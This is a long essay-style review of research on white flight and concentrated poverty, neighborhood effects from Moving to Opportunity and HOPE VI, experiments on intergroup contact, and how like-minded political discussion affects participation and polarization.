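When discrimination confined Black Americans to a few districts, doctors, teachers, factory workers and the unemployed lived near one another. In Wilson's account, the families with regular wages kept the local churches, shops and schools going. They told neighbors about job openings, and children who saw adults leave for work each morning expected to do the same. When these families moved out, the poor families who stayed lost these connections.

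Factories were closing or moving to the suburbs at the same time. A district with many working families can keep its institutions through a recession, but one with few may not. Wilson thought both changes mattered, and his later work put more weight on the loss of jobs.

When better-off families leave a neighborhood, its poverty rate can rise without anyone becoming poorer. If 30 of 100 families are poor, and 25 of the other 70 move away and leave their homes empty, the rate rises from 30 to 40 percent. Wilson saw this pattern in Chicago's mostly Black neighborhoods, which lost middle-class Black families during the 1970s while the number of poor families hardly changed. Researchers often call a neighborhood extremely poor when its poverty rate reaches 40 percent. The share of urban Americans living in such neighborhoods rose from 3 percent in 1970 to 4.5 percent in 1990, according to figures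 cited in *Migration Patterns and the Growth of High-Poverty Neighborhoods, 1970–1990* (Quillian 1998).

### Segregation as a rival explanation

The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton argued in *American Apartheid* (1993) that racial segregation and rising poverty could produce the same result even if the middle class stayed.

Take a city where a quarter of the residents are Black, and where 30 percent of Black residents and 10 percent of white residents are poor, roughly the national rates at the time. If both groups were evenly spread, 15 percent of the people in every neighborhood would be poor. Under complete segregation, the rate in Black neighborhoods would be 30 percent. If a recession then adds 10 points to Black poverty, the poverty rate rises by 2.5 points in every neighborhood of the mixed city. In the segregated city, the whole increase falls on Black neighborhoods,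 where the rate reaches 40 percent.

This explains why extreme poverty was so much more common in Black neighborhoods than in white ones. It explains the timing less well, because segregation fell slightly between 1970 and 1990 while the number of extremely poor neighborhoods grew.

In *Migration, segregation, and the geographic concentration of poverty*, Massey, Gross and Shibuya (1994) tested Wilson's explanation against their own, using a survey that had interviewed the same American families every year since 1968. They found little support for Wilson's. Poor Black residents moved out of poor neighborhoods more often than better-off Black residents did. In a simulated city, Black families' exposure to poverty fell far more when Black and white movers had the same chances of reaching each kind of neighborhood than when middle-class residents stopped leaving.

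Quillian objected that the first result counted every move out of a poor neighborhood, and most of those moves ended in another poor neighborhood. Poor people rent more often, so they move more often. He also pointed out that a rate of moving doesn't show which places are growing. Suppose 80 of 100 people live in poor neighborhoods. If 30 percent of them move to nonpoor neighborhoods, and 55 percent of the other 20 move to poor ones, the poor neighborhoods lose 24 people and gain only 11.

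He therefore counted net movement. Between 1979 and 1990, nonpoor Black residents moved into mostly white, nonpoor neighborhoods fast enough to raise their numbers there by 35 to 45 percent in a decade. Poor Black residents moved into such places about as often as they moved out. Wilson was right to that extent. But white residents were leaving the neighborhoods that Black families moved to, and many of those neighborhoods soon stopped being mostly white. Middle-class Black families could therefore leave poor neighborhoods in large numbers and still live in segregated ones, as Massey and Denton had found.

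But Quillian also found that poverty among people who stayed in poor neighborhoods did not systematically rise faster than among people who stayed elsewhere. The main exception was moderately poor Black neighborhoods during the recession of the early 1980s. This counts against the idea that departures had a large, quick effect on the incomes of families who remained, but a yearly measure of poverty would miss harm to children that appeared only when they grew up.

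Neighborhoods can also become poorer for reasons that have little to do with migration. *Residential Mobility of the Poor and the Growth of Poverty* (Cooke 2010) followed inner suburbs from 1989 to 2005 and found that their poverty rates changed mostly because residents fell into poverty or climbed out of it.

### Why the same places stay poor

In *Great American City* (2012), the sociologist Robert Sampson found that Chicago neighborhoods that were poor in the 1960s tended to be poor decades later, although many of their residents had changed. This suggests that a neighborhood's poverty doesn't depend only on who lives there.

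One of Sampson's explanations is "collective efficacy", meaning neighbors' trust in one another and their willingness to step in, such as when teenagers skip school or fight in the street. In a 1997 study of 343 Chicago neighborhoods, he and two colleagues found less violence where residents reported more collective efficacy, even after accounting for poverty. Frequent moves and concentrated disadvantage were each associated with lower collective efficacy, so when people keep leaving a neighborhood because of violence, those who remain may find it harder to control.

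A bad reputation may also help keep a neighborhood poor, because families with a choice avoid it. Sampson found that residents' shared belief that a neighborhood was disorderly predicted its later poverty better than the litter and graffiti his researchers recorded. These are correlations, though, and residents may have known about problems the researchers could not see from the street.

### A lottery for leaving

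People in poor neighborhoods earn less, on average, than people elsewhere, but that does not prove a neighborhood effect, which is a place's influence on its residents beyond their own characteristics. Parents who leave may be healthier, more determined or better connected than those who stay, and their children might have done well anywhere. This is the selection objection, and a lottery is the most convincing way to answer it.

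From 1994 to 1998, the American government ran the Moving to Opportunity experiment, which enrolled 4,604 low-income families with children who lived in public or subsidized housing in very poor parts of Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. A lottery assigned each family to one of three groups. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) later used tax records to find out how the children fared. The table covers those who were under 13 at the time of the lottery.

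| Group | What the family received | Share who used the voucher | Average neighborhood poverty until age 18 | Gain in yearly earnings for children who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Rent voucher, valid for the first year only where poverty was below 10 percent, and help with the search | 48% | About 19% for those who moved | $3,477 |
| Section 8 | Ordinary rent voucher | 66% | About 29% for those who moved | $1,723 |
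| Control | No voucher, but the family could stay in public housing | – | 41% | – |

The early economic results were disappointing. Adults in families offered a voucher felt safer and had better mental and physical health, but they earned no more than the control group. Later tax records also showed no earnings gain. Adults who moved with an experimental voucher lost an estimated $734 a year in earnings, and a gain above 12 percent is very unlikely. An evaluation based on data from 2008 and 2009 found no economic benefit for the children either.

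Chetty and his coauthors showed why that evaluation had missed a gain in earnings. Most of the younger children had been too young for their earnings to be informative, and the evaluators had combined them with children who moved as teenagers. By 2012, more of the younger ones were in their mid-twenties. Those whose families were offered an experimental voucher earned $1,624 more than the control group, which averaged $11,270. Only about half of the families used the voucher, so the estimated gain for children who moved was about twice as large, or 31 percent. The offer also raised college attendance at ages 18 to 20 from 16.5 to 19 percent.

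Children who were 13 to 18 at the time of the lottery seemed to do slightly worse if their families received the offer, although the difference could be due to chance. A teenager who moves far away loses friends and has only a few years to benefit from the new place.

Chetty and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that their result came from dividing the experiment by age, sex, race and city until some group seemed to benefit. They had predicted the age pattern from other data before they looked for it in the experiment. They also simulated the lottery 5,000 times, reassigning families to groups at random, and fewer than 1 percent of the simulations produced results as strong in any of 12 subgroups.

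The lottery controls for selection among the families who applied, but it cannot show what would happen to families who never wanted to leave. It also cannot fully separate the benefit of more years in a better neighborhood from the harm of moving at a later age.

### Years of childhood in a better place

Far more families move without a lottery, and their children's ages can help with the selection problem. Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren used American tax records to follow more than five million families that moved, and compared children who made the same kind of move at different ages.

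If children raised entirely in the new place end up 10 percentiles higher in the national income ranking than those raised in the old one, children who move at age 5 end up about 8 percentiles higher, according to a chart in a lecture by Chetty. Chetty and Hendren estimated that each additional year of childhood in the new place closed about 4 percent of the gap, or 0.4 percentiles in this example. Part of the gain might come from the sort of parents who choose better places. But if parents explained all of it, children who moved at 15 should have gained just as much as those who moved at 5, and they gained much less.

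Parents who move while their children are small could still differ from those who wait, so Chetty and Hendren compared siblings, who have the same parents but spend different numbers of years in the new place. They found much the same pattern.

Chyn (2018), in *Moved to Opportunity*, studied families who had not chosen to move. In the 1990s, Chicago's housing authority closed some high-rise public housing blocks, usually those in the worst repair, and gave the tenants vouchers. Nearby blocks in the same projects stayed open. Three years later, the displaced families lived in neighborhoods with 21 percent less poverty and 42 percent less violent crime than families from the blocks that stayed open. As young adults, the displaced children were 9 percent more likely to have a job than children from those blocks and earned 16 percent more, though this was only $602 a year. They also had 14 percent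 fewer arrests for violent crimes.

These results show that moving can also benefit children whose families did not volunteer to move. Older children in Chicago gained too, unlike the teenagers in Moving to Opportunity. Such gains may depend on how bad the old neighborhood was. Chyn cites a Toronto study by Oreopoulos, which found that children in public housing did not benefit from living in a less poor area. Toronto's projects had much less crime and racial segregation than Chicago's.

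Few families with a housing voucher move to the neighborhoods that help children most, and a more recent experiment suggests that this is often because of practical barriers rather than preference. In Creating Moves to Opportunity, housing authorities in Seattle and the surrounding county chose voucher holders by lottery and offered them help with the search, introductions to landlords and some money for deposits. This help raised the share who moved to neighborhoods where poor children tend to do well from 15 to 53 percent. The experiment measured only moves, and any effect on the children's adult earnings won't be known for years.

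### From those who leave to those who stay

All of these designs measure how leaving affects the people who leave, but Wilson's claim was about those who stay. In Bénabou's models, too, the children who lose out are those whose better-off neighbors have moved away. No lottery has assigned families to lose their neighbors in this way.

The gains to children who move to less poor neighborhoods may not equal the losses to children who stay while their neighborhood gets poorer. A recent study of rebuilt public housing, discussed below, calculates from Moving to Opportunity that each childhood year in a neighborhood with a poverty rate 10 points lower raises later earnings by 2.1 percent. If the effect worked equally in reverse, the 25 departures that took a neighborhood from 30 to 40 percent poverty would cost each remaining child about 2 percent of adult earnings for each childhood year spent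 there. But a child who moves also gets a different school, different streets and different police, while a child who stays keeps all of these, at least at first, along with their friends.

A related weakness is that Chyn compared the displaced children with those in the blocks left standing. If the closures harmed the children who stayed, for example by emptying the playground or the school, part of the apparent gain from leaving would reflect that harm. But the people who left were as poor as those who remained, so this was not the departure of better-off people that worried Wilson.

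Comparing whole cities is a better test of whether segregation harms the people it isolates. If it does, Black residents should do worse in more segregated cities, whichever neighborhood they live in. In *Are Ghettos Good or Bad?* (1997), David Cutler and Edward Glaeser found that Black young adults in more segregated metropolitan areas had less schooling, were less likely to work and were more likely to be single parents. A fall in segregation of one standard deviation, a moderate difference between cities, would remove about a third of the gap between Black and white young adults on most of their measures.

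Comparing entire cities removes the effect of which families sort into which neighborhood, but cities also differ from one another. For instance, poor job prospects for Black workers might cause segregation. Cutler and Glaeser tried to get around this by using features such as the number of rivers, which can divide a city into separate districts. This solution is imperfect because rivers may also affect young people by dividing local government, as Hoxby's work on streams and school districts suggests.

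In *The Wrong Side(s) of the Tracks* (2011), Elizabeth Ananat used railroad layouts to study the effects of segregation. By the late 19th century, tracks had cut some northern cities into many pieces, while other cities had a similar length of track but larger undivided areas. When Black migrants arrived later, the more divided cities became more segregated. Ananat found that this additional segregation raised poverty among Black residents and lowered it among white residents. If she is right, segregation shifted disadvantage from white residents to Black residents, and white residents had a material reason to maintain it. Her results describe who lived in each city, so they may partly reflect later moves between cities.

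Derenoncourt (2022), in *Can you move to opportunity?*, comes closest to tracing how a wave of departures affected later generations. She predicted Black migration to northern cities between 1940 and 1970 from conditions in the South, much as Boustan did in her study of white flight, then looked at how children from those cities fared decades later. Where the inflow was one standard deviation larger, children from low-income families ended up 3.6 percentiles lower in the income ranking, with about 11 percent less income. Derenoncourt attributes 27 percent of the present gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the urban North to changes that followed the migration.

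Derenoncourt found that growing up in the affected areas accounted for the entire loss, so it can't be explained by struggling families later gathering in these cities. She used Chetty and Hendren's estimates of how a year of childhood in each area affects a child, regardless of family. Factory closures also fit the evidence poorly, because low-income white men from the same areas lost much less than Black men did, and the migration of white southerners had no comparable effect.

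White families' departure from shared neighborhoods and public schools was only one of the changes. From the late 1960s the same cities also had worse riots, more murders and higher rates of imprisonment. City governments spent more on police but no more on education or health. Derenoncourt's method estimates the combined effect of everything that followed the migration, so it cannot show how much better Black children would have done if white families had stayed but the other changes had still happened.

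Her study also suggests that the benefits of vouchers might shrink if many more families used them. Moving north nearly doubled the original migrants' wages, but their grandchildren gained less from growing up there because other people had reacted to the newcomers. Moving to Opportunity sent a few thousand families to many different neighborhoods, too few for the existing residents to leave in response. A program for millions could prompt those residents to leave, and the families could end up once more in places the better-off had left.

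### When better-off families come back

Another way to learn what happens when better-off people leave is to study places they move into. Between 1993 and 2010, a federal program called HOPE VI used $17 billion of public and private money to replace 262 run-down public housing projects with a mixture of public housing and homes for people with higher incomes. Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, compared these projects with similar ones that the program did not replace.

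Average adult income in the rebuilt neighborhoods rose by 45 percent relative to the others, but only because richer people moved in. Adults in public housing earned no more than before, though their children benefited. Each year of childhood in a rebuilt project instead of an unrebuilt one raised their household income at about age 30 by 2.8 percent. Children who moved in after the rebuilding stayed for five years on average, which gives a gain of about 14 percent. They were also more likely to go to college, and the boys were less likely to end up in prison.

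Selection is a serious worry here because some rebuilt projects screened tenants for criminal records or bad credit. Chetty and colleagues therefore compared siblings, since a younger child usually spends more years in the new home than an older one. The gain per year was almost the same within families as across them.

The original tenants saw little of this improvement. Only 28 percent of their households had returned by 2014, partly because the new developments had fewer public housing units. The tenants' children often did better elsewhere, as Chyn also found, but many families lost their homes and neighbors. The program shows that a poor neighborhood can become a better place for poor children, but most of the children who benefited from the rebuilt neighborhoods had not lived there before.

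Some housing projects lost buildings that were never replaced. Children who later moved into the remaining buildings did no better or worse than children in similar projects, so reducing the population of a poor neighborhood was not enough to help them. This is also evidence that departures alone do little harm, but it is mild because the tenants who left were poor and the children arrived after they had gone.

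Contact with the surrounding area seems to have mattered most. Children in public housing gained more when children of their own age, sex and race within a mile came from richer families, and gained nothing where those peers were poorest. This held even among children in the same project, so better buildings or a better-run program cannot explain it. Phone data showed residents of rebuilt projects spending 35 percent more time in the surrounding neighborhood. Among children from rebuilt projects who shared a home with anyone as adults, 13 percent lived with someone who had grown up nearby, compared with 8 percent of those from projects that had not changed.

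This supports the part of Wilson's argument about connections. It also suggests that distance matters less than he implied, because better-off families already lived within a mile of many isolated projects. Chetty and colleagues found no sign that children in the surrounding area lost anything, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss. Across the country, children in richer neighborhoods with closer ties to poorer ones did about as well as other rich children. If those ties cause the gains associated with them, well-off families could stay near poorer ones with little harm to their own children.

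Friendship is the most likely explanation for the income gains among children in the rebuilt projects. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests that social circles affect upward mobility* reports that friendships between richer and poorer people predict a poor child's prospects better than a community's social cohesion or volunteering rate does. Among low-income students at high schools near the rebuilt projects, the share of friends who came from high-income families rose by 1.7 percentage points. Only 8 percent of students at these schools lived in public housing, so the increase among those children could have been much larger. It would have to be about 11.5 points for friendship to explain their whole gain in income, which is possible, but nobody has measured it.

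Living or studying close together does not guarantee such friendships. Low-income Americans have few rich friends partly because they seldom meet rich people and, about equally, because they befriend fewer of those they do meet. In Oregon's public schools, according to *Peer Income Exposure Across the Income Distribution* (2025), affluent children are the most cut off from classmates with different incomes, while poor and middle-income children have classmates from a fairly even mix of incomes.

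## Experiments on contact between groups

Poor children may gain from richer neighbors mainly by befriending them, and many never do. Research on prejudice has similarly found that people don't always get to know those they live near. If mixing groups reliably makes them less hostile, a town loses some goodwill when it becomes less mixed, and exit-based pluralism has to count that as a harm. Separation does less harm than its critics claim if mixing has little effect.

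### Allport's conditions

The psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that contact between groups can reduce prejudice, an idea now known as the contact hypothesis. He didn't expect this of all contact. When contact was merely casual, he warned, "the more contact the more trouble". He listed four conditions under which it should help:

- The groups have equal status in the situation where they meet.
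- They share a goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

A mixed sports team with a supportive coach meets all four conditions, but a family and its cleaner may see each other every day without having equal status.

Some of the early evidence came from public housing. In 1951, Deutsch and Collins compared white housewives in two Newark projects, which put Black and white tenants in separate buildings, with those in two New York projects, which assigned apartments without regard to race. The New York women had better contact with their Black neighbors, thought more highly of them and were more supportive of mixed housing. But the women had not been randomly assigned to the two cities, so the groups may have differed from the start.

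*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. It counted only face-to-face contact and generally left out studies that inferred contact from living in a mixed neighborhood, because neighbors may never speak. More contact was associated with less prejudice in 94 percent of the samples, with an average correlation of −0.21. The correlation was stronger in programs designed around Allport's conditions (−0.29) than elsewhere (−0.20), so the conditions seemed helpful but not essential.

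Only 5 percent of this research was true experiments. In the rest, the link between contact and tolerance might have arisen because tolerant people sought out more contact. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the link should then have been weaker in true experiments and where people had no choice about the contact, but it was stronger in both. A harder problem was that researchers and journals tend not to publish weak results. Most checks for missing studies were reassuring, but one suggested that many small studies with weak results were missing, and correcting for them left no significant overall link.

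### Stricter reviews, smaller effects

Two later reviews were more selective. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, kept only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, searched public registries for experiments whose researchers had stated in advance what they would measure, and counted only the main outcomes those researchers had named. The table gives the average reduction in prejudice, in standard deviations.

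| Review | Evidence included | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomized comparisons | 0.39 |
| Paluck and colleagues, strictest subset | 3 studies with analysis plans fixed in advance | 0.016 |
| Lowe | 25 registered experiments that isolated the effect of contact | 0.08 |

If prejudice follows a bell curve, a reduction of 0.39 standard deviations makes the average participant less prejudiced than about 65 percent of people who had no such contact, and a reduction of 0.08 makes them less prejudiced than about 53 percent.

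Publication bias probably explains much of the difference. Among the 27 comparisons, larger studies found weaker effects, which is typical when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Three studies with fixed plans are too few to be conclusive, but Lowe's larger collection also shows a small benefit. He predicts that about three-quarters of future contact programs would reduce prejudice at least slightly. Programs that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had a slightly larger effect, at 0.13.

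Neither review can show what white flight did to racial attitudes. Paluck and colleagues found no randomized study of racial or ethnic contact that included anyone over 25. None of the 41 experiments in Lowe's full collection dealt with race relations.

The contact was also brief, with a median of about an hour, but longer contact was no more effective. Lowe describes experiments in Norway in which army recruits shared rooms for eight weeks, with equal rank, common tasks and officers in charge. Those who lived with ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic but were no more likely to think that immigrants make Norway a better place to live. In Hungarian schools, researchers assigned seats at random, which gave some students several hundred hours beside a classmate from another ethnic group. They detected no effect on discrimination or friendship.

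### Teammates and opponents

Contact with members of another group changes how people treat those they have met more than how they treat the rest of that group. Lowe found that, in the few experiments that measured both, the effect on the wider group was 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations smaller.

A study of football leagues in northern Iraq shows how large this gap can be. In 2014, the armed group ISIS drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes, and many of them believed that their Muslim neighbors had helped. Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, invited amateur teams of displaced Christians to play in two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players. A lottery decided whether these players were Muslims, who had also fled ISIS, or more Christians.

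Christians with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to say they wouldn't mind a mixed team next season. They were 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims. Part of that last difference may come from players who kept training with their old teammates, although 15 percent of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from elsewhere.

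Mousa found no detectable change in how the players treated Muslim strangers. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city a 40-minute drive away, and invited them all to a mixed dinner with their families. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to visit the restaurant or attend the dinner. They were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors. The voucher was a hard test, because a trip to Mosul takes more time and courage than a vote for a prize, but the result still matters because people in a divided country have to deal with strangers as well as teammates.

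Lowe (2021), in *Types of Contact*, randomly assigned Indian men to cricket teams with players from their own caste or from several castes, and also randomized which teams they played against, so contact could take place between rivals as well as teammates. Having teammates from other castes increased friendships across caste lines and reduced favoritism toward the men's own caste. Men whose teammates all came from other castes picked about 50 percent more other-caste players for a future match than men from single-caste teams.

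Facing opponents from other castes generally reduced dealings across caste lines, although Lowe's later review describes these negative estimates as imprecise. The evidence for a benefit from teammates of other castes is therefore stronger than the evidence for harm from opponents of other castes. The benefit was similar whether Lowe paid players for their own performance or for the team's, so it persisted despite some rivalry within the team.

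### Exposure without conversation

Allport's warning about casual contact has some experimental support. *Causal Effect of Intergroup Contact on Exclusionary Attitudes* (Enos, 2014) describes a 2012 experiment on railway commuters around Boston. Enos sent pairs of native Spanish speakers, who didn't know its purpose, to stand on randomly chosen platforms for several days. According to Harvard Magazine's *Unraveling “Racial Threat”*, the mostly white passengers became much more likely to agree with statements such as "We should restrict immigration from Mexico".

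Enos did not arrange for anyone to talk. EGAP's *Brief 12*, a summary from a network of researchers who run political field experiments, stresses that hearing people speak Spanish was enough to change attitudes, and adds that hostility tends to fade with repeated exposure. MPR News' *Mass transit and the way we break racial, ethnic barriers* (2014) reports that attitudes had hardened after three days but had begun to reverse after ten, and treats this as an argument for more public transport. That reading is too hopeful, because a reaction that fades over a week, though less worrying than one that lasts, does not show that exposure made anyone more tolerant than before.

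Enos found a similar pattern around public housing in Chicago. White voters who lived near certain projects voted Republican more often than white voters farther away, and the difference disappeared after the city demolished the projects. The demolitions also changed many other things about those areas, so this evidence is weaker than the train experiment's, but it concerns people who had lived near one another for years.

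### Trust in diverse neighborhoods

In *E Pluribus Unum* (2007), the political scientist Robert Putnam used a survey of about 30,000 Americans to argue that people of all races "hunker down" in ethnically diverse neighborhoods. They trust others less, even members of their own race, have fewer friends and cooperate less. He thought this was a short-run effect and expected immigration and diversity to bring important benefits in the long run.

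If Putnam is right, uniform towns have an advantage that critics of exit tend to overlook. In a reply to Putnam summarized in The Wilson Quarterly (2008), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that people join in community life more readily when their neighbors share their values.

But diverse places could have lower average trust even if diversity lowered nobody's trust. Suppose that in every town, 60 percent of white residents and 30 percent of Black residents say that most people can be trusted. The average would be 57 percent in a town that is 90 percent white and 10 percent Black, and 45 percent in a town that is half white and half Black. Diverse neighborhoods also tend to be poorer and to have more people moving in and out, and both are associated with lower trust.

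Putnam had adjusted for race, income and many other factors, and the link between diversity and lower trust remained. Abascal and Baldassarri (2015) reanalyzed his data in *Love Thy Neighbor?* and found that race, economic conditions and how long people had lived in a place predicted trust better than diversity did. They also argued that a diversity index doesn't show who lives among whom. In the United States, a white person in a more diverse place usually has more neighbors of other races, while a Black or Hispanic person often has more neighbors of their own group. When Abascal and Baldassarri analyzed each group separately, only white people were less trusting where they had more neighbors of other races.

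Later estimates of the effect Putnam reported are much smaller. In *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (2020), Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov combined 87 studies and found that trust was lower in more diverse places, but the partial correlation was only about −0.03, which means diversity accounts for well under 1 percent of the variation in trust. The link was stronger for trust in neighbors than for trust in general, so it may not be due to chance alone.

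Group size may also matter. Bazzi and colleagues, cited in Lowe's review, studied an Indonesian resettlement program and found more integration in communities with many small ethnic groups than in those with a few large ones. They measured integration partly by whether families spoke the national language at home. Perhaps a large group can more easily keep to itself.

### Meeting on equal terms

In Lowe's review, experiments with in-person contact that met Allport's four conditions did no better than the rest. But the experiments also differed in many other ways. When researchers varied a single condition within an experiment, meeting that condition usually helped.

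In Mexico, Greene and colleagues paired supporters of rival parties for a ten-minute task. They told some pairs that both partners' answers would count equally toward a reward, and others that only one partner's would. Both versions made people more tolerant at first, but the effect lasted only in pairs whose answers counted equally. In an Indian factory, Ghosh put Hindus and Muslims on the same production teams. Mixing improved Hindus' attitudes only on teams whose work required constant coordination, even though output fell on those teams.

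Keeping groups apart might itself also do harm. Scacco and Warren offered 16 weeks of computer classes to Christian and Muslim men in Nigeria. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice, but men in single-religion classes later discriminated more than men who had taken no class. If this effect were general, it would be a serious problem for exit-based pluralism, but when Lowe combined the five experiments that allowed this comparison, time spent only with one's own group did not increase prejudice on average.

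Friendly contact doesn't necessarily lead to fair treatment. *Meta-Analysis of the “Ironic” Effects of Intergroup Contact* covers 98 studies of disadvantaged groups, whose members perceived slightly less injustice when they had more contact with other groups. The correlation was only −0.07 and may have other explanations, but it is a reason not to judge contact only by the warm feelings it produces.

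Cooperation between people of equal standing has the best record of any form of contact between groups, and it mainly produces ties among those who take part. Living in the same neighborhood does not ensure such cooperation. Neighbors may wait for the same train in silence, or meet mostly as opponents in a dispute over the school budget. People who live in separate towns can still cooperate at work or play in the same league. Separation is therefore likely to do the most harm when the same groups are separated in housing, school, work and leisure, because they then have nowhere left to form those ties.

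## Political talk among the like-minded and across party lines

Teammates and colleagues can get on well for years without mentioning politics. Critics who fear that citizens will stop deliberating together worry more about the conversations that do turn to politics, because that is where people hear why others disagree with them. Such conversations are already one-sided. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that Americans were more isolated from the other side among the people they chose to discuss politics with than in any other setting they compared.

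### What people gain and lose by hearing disagreement

The political scientist Diana Mutz (2002), in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, used two national surveys to study political conversations. In the main one, taken shortly before the 1996 presidential election, 780 Americans each named up to three people they talked to, for a total of more than 1,700. They answered five questions about each person, such as which candidate the person favored and how often the two disagreed. Mutz combined the answers into a score for cross-cutting exposure, giving more weight to people with whom the respondent often talked politics.

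Respondents usually judge their friends correctly. The other survey, from the 1992 election, also included the friends, and 78 percent of respondents' judgments about them were correct.

Mutz (2002) found in *Cross-Cutting Social Networks* that people with more exposure to opposing political views knew more of the reasons behind those views. They were also more tolerant, meaning more willing to uphold the civil liberties of political groups they disliked. A laboratory experiment that varied whether people encountered views they agreed or disagreed with supported the idea that exposure to opposing views causes tolerance.

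But people whose friends disagreed with them about politics were also less likely to vote, took part in fewer campaign activities, such as giving money or putting up a sign, and decided later whom to support. These differences remained after accounting for their interest in politics and the strength of their party loyalty.

Mutz concluded in *Hearing the Other Side* (2006) that the democratic ideals of deliberation and participation are in tension, because talking with people who disagree helps citizens deliberate, while like-minded company encourages them to take part. A like-minded town might therefore have high turnout and many volunteers but few residents who could explain why the next town votes differently.

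### Why disagreement might discourage people

Mutz tested two explanations. One is ambivalence, meaning that people who hear good arguments on both sides become unsure which to take. The other is the wish to avoid conflict, because taking sides risks upsetting a friend or colleague.

She measured ambivalence from ratings of the two candidates a person liked best, on a scale where 5 is neutral. The score is the average distance of the two ratings from 5, minus the gap between the ratings. Someone who gives both candidates a 9 is highly ambivalent and scores 4. Someone who gives both a 5 is indifferent and scores 0, and someone who gives one a 9 and the other a 1 scores −4.

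Ambivalent people took part less in politics, but accounting for ambivalence usually weakened the link between disagreement and inactivity only slightly. The wish to avoid conflict mattered more. Disagreement discouraged voting and caused ambivalence mainly among people who said they disliked face-to-face arguments.

Mutz considered this the more troubling explanation, because a person who stays out of politics to keep the peace isn't doing what a deliberative citizen should, unlike one who can't decide after weighing both sides. A weakness of the explanation is that disagreement seemed to discourage voting as much as more public acts, even though ballots are secret. She suggested that people who say they voted are usually asked for whom, and that some abstain to avoid the question.

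### Whether the tradeoff survives

Later research casts doubt on the claim that exposure to opposing political views reduces participation. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation* (Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) combined 48 studies of more than 70,000 people. The average correlation between exposure and participation was 0.002, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.05, so any average effect is very small. The result was similar for online and offline participation, and for surveys and experiments.

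*The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025) repeated a 1996 survey before the 2020 election, with nearly identical questions. The average number of people with whom Americans discussed politics had risen from 1.66 to 2.01, and the share who could name nobody had fallen from 24 to 13 percent. Almost all the growth came from like-minded partners. The number of partners with opposing views had hardly changed, despite the common belief that Americans had stopped talking across party lines.

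Her earlier score combined allies and opponents into a single balance, so it could not show which group mattered. When she counted them separately, people with more like-minded discussion partners were more likely to vote and less tolerant, while the number of opponents had no significant link to voting. She acknowledged that her earlier emphasis on opponents had been misplaced.

The tradeoff therefore remains, but in a weaker form. Hearing opponents doesn't seem to discourage people from voting, but having many political allies is associated with both more participation and less tolerance. Someone who discusses politics with one ally and one opponent, and then adds two more allies, still hears the opponent, who is now one of four discussion partners instead of one of two.

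The changes between the two surveys fit this account. Turnout rose from 52 percent in 1996 to over 66 percent in 2020, and tolerance fell about 9 percent from its earlier level. The gap between how many reasons people could give for their own side and how many for the other more than doubled, mostly because they had learned more reasons for their own. But much else changed in those 24 years, and intolerant people may prefer to talk with people who agree with them.

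Mutz takes the stable number of opponents as a sign that most people run into disagreement by accident. In the earlier data, people with jobs heard more of it. People with higher incomes and more education heard less, which she attributed to their greater control over their surroundings. Exit gives more people the same control. This is a reason to worry about it even if few people move for political reasons, because they may run into less disagreement without having tried to avoid it.

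### How like-minded groups become more extreme

Like-minded people tend to hold more extreme versions of their views after discussing them with each other, an effect called group polarization. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009) argues that it helps create extreme movements but also affects ordinary matters such as what people eat and where they live.

Psychologists usually give two explanations. The first is that people in a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side. Suppose six people favor a new tram line. Each knows three reasons for it and one against, and no two people know the same reason. If they share everything, each person hears 15 new reasons for the tram and five against. Now suppose three of the six are opponents instead, each knowing three reasons against the tram and one for it. A supporter would then hear nine new reasons for it and 11 against.

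The second explanation is social comparison. People like to think they hold their group's values at least as firmly as the other members do. A woman who rates her support for the tram at 7 out of 10 may consider herself an enthusiast until she learns that the others average 8. She can then move to 9 without hearing any new arguments.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the idea on 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants gave their opinions privately before and after. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities' groups ended up further apart. Opinions within the groups also became more alike.

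The experiment closely resembles the two-town example, in which people separate and then talk mainly to their own side. But it was small and had no mixed groups for comparison. It also can't show how long the new opinions lasted, or what happens in a real town, where residents discuss politics only now and then and still see national news.

In a British experiment described in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) randomly assigned Labour and Conservative supporters to discuss a new immigration and asylum policy either with their own side or in a mixed group. The discussions took place over Zoom and lasted 30 minutes, according to de Kleer's summary, *Echo Chambers Polarize*. Supporters of the two parties were further apart on the policy and more affectively polarized after talking with their own side than after talking in mixed groups.

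In a 2021 survey by Hobolt and colleagues, Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative rated their feelings toward the two parties over 20 points further apart than Conservatives with evenly mixed friends did. The pattern was the same for Labour supporters. But people who detest the other party may choose their friends accordingly, or its supporters may avoid them. The experiment rules this out, although half an hour with strangers is much less exposure than years among like-minded friends.

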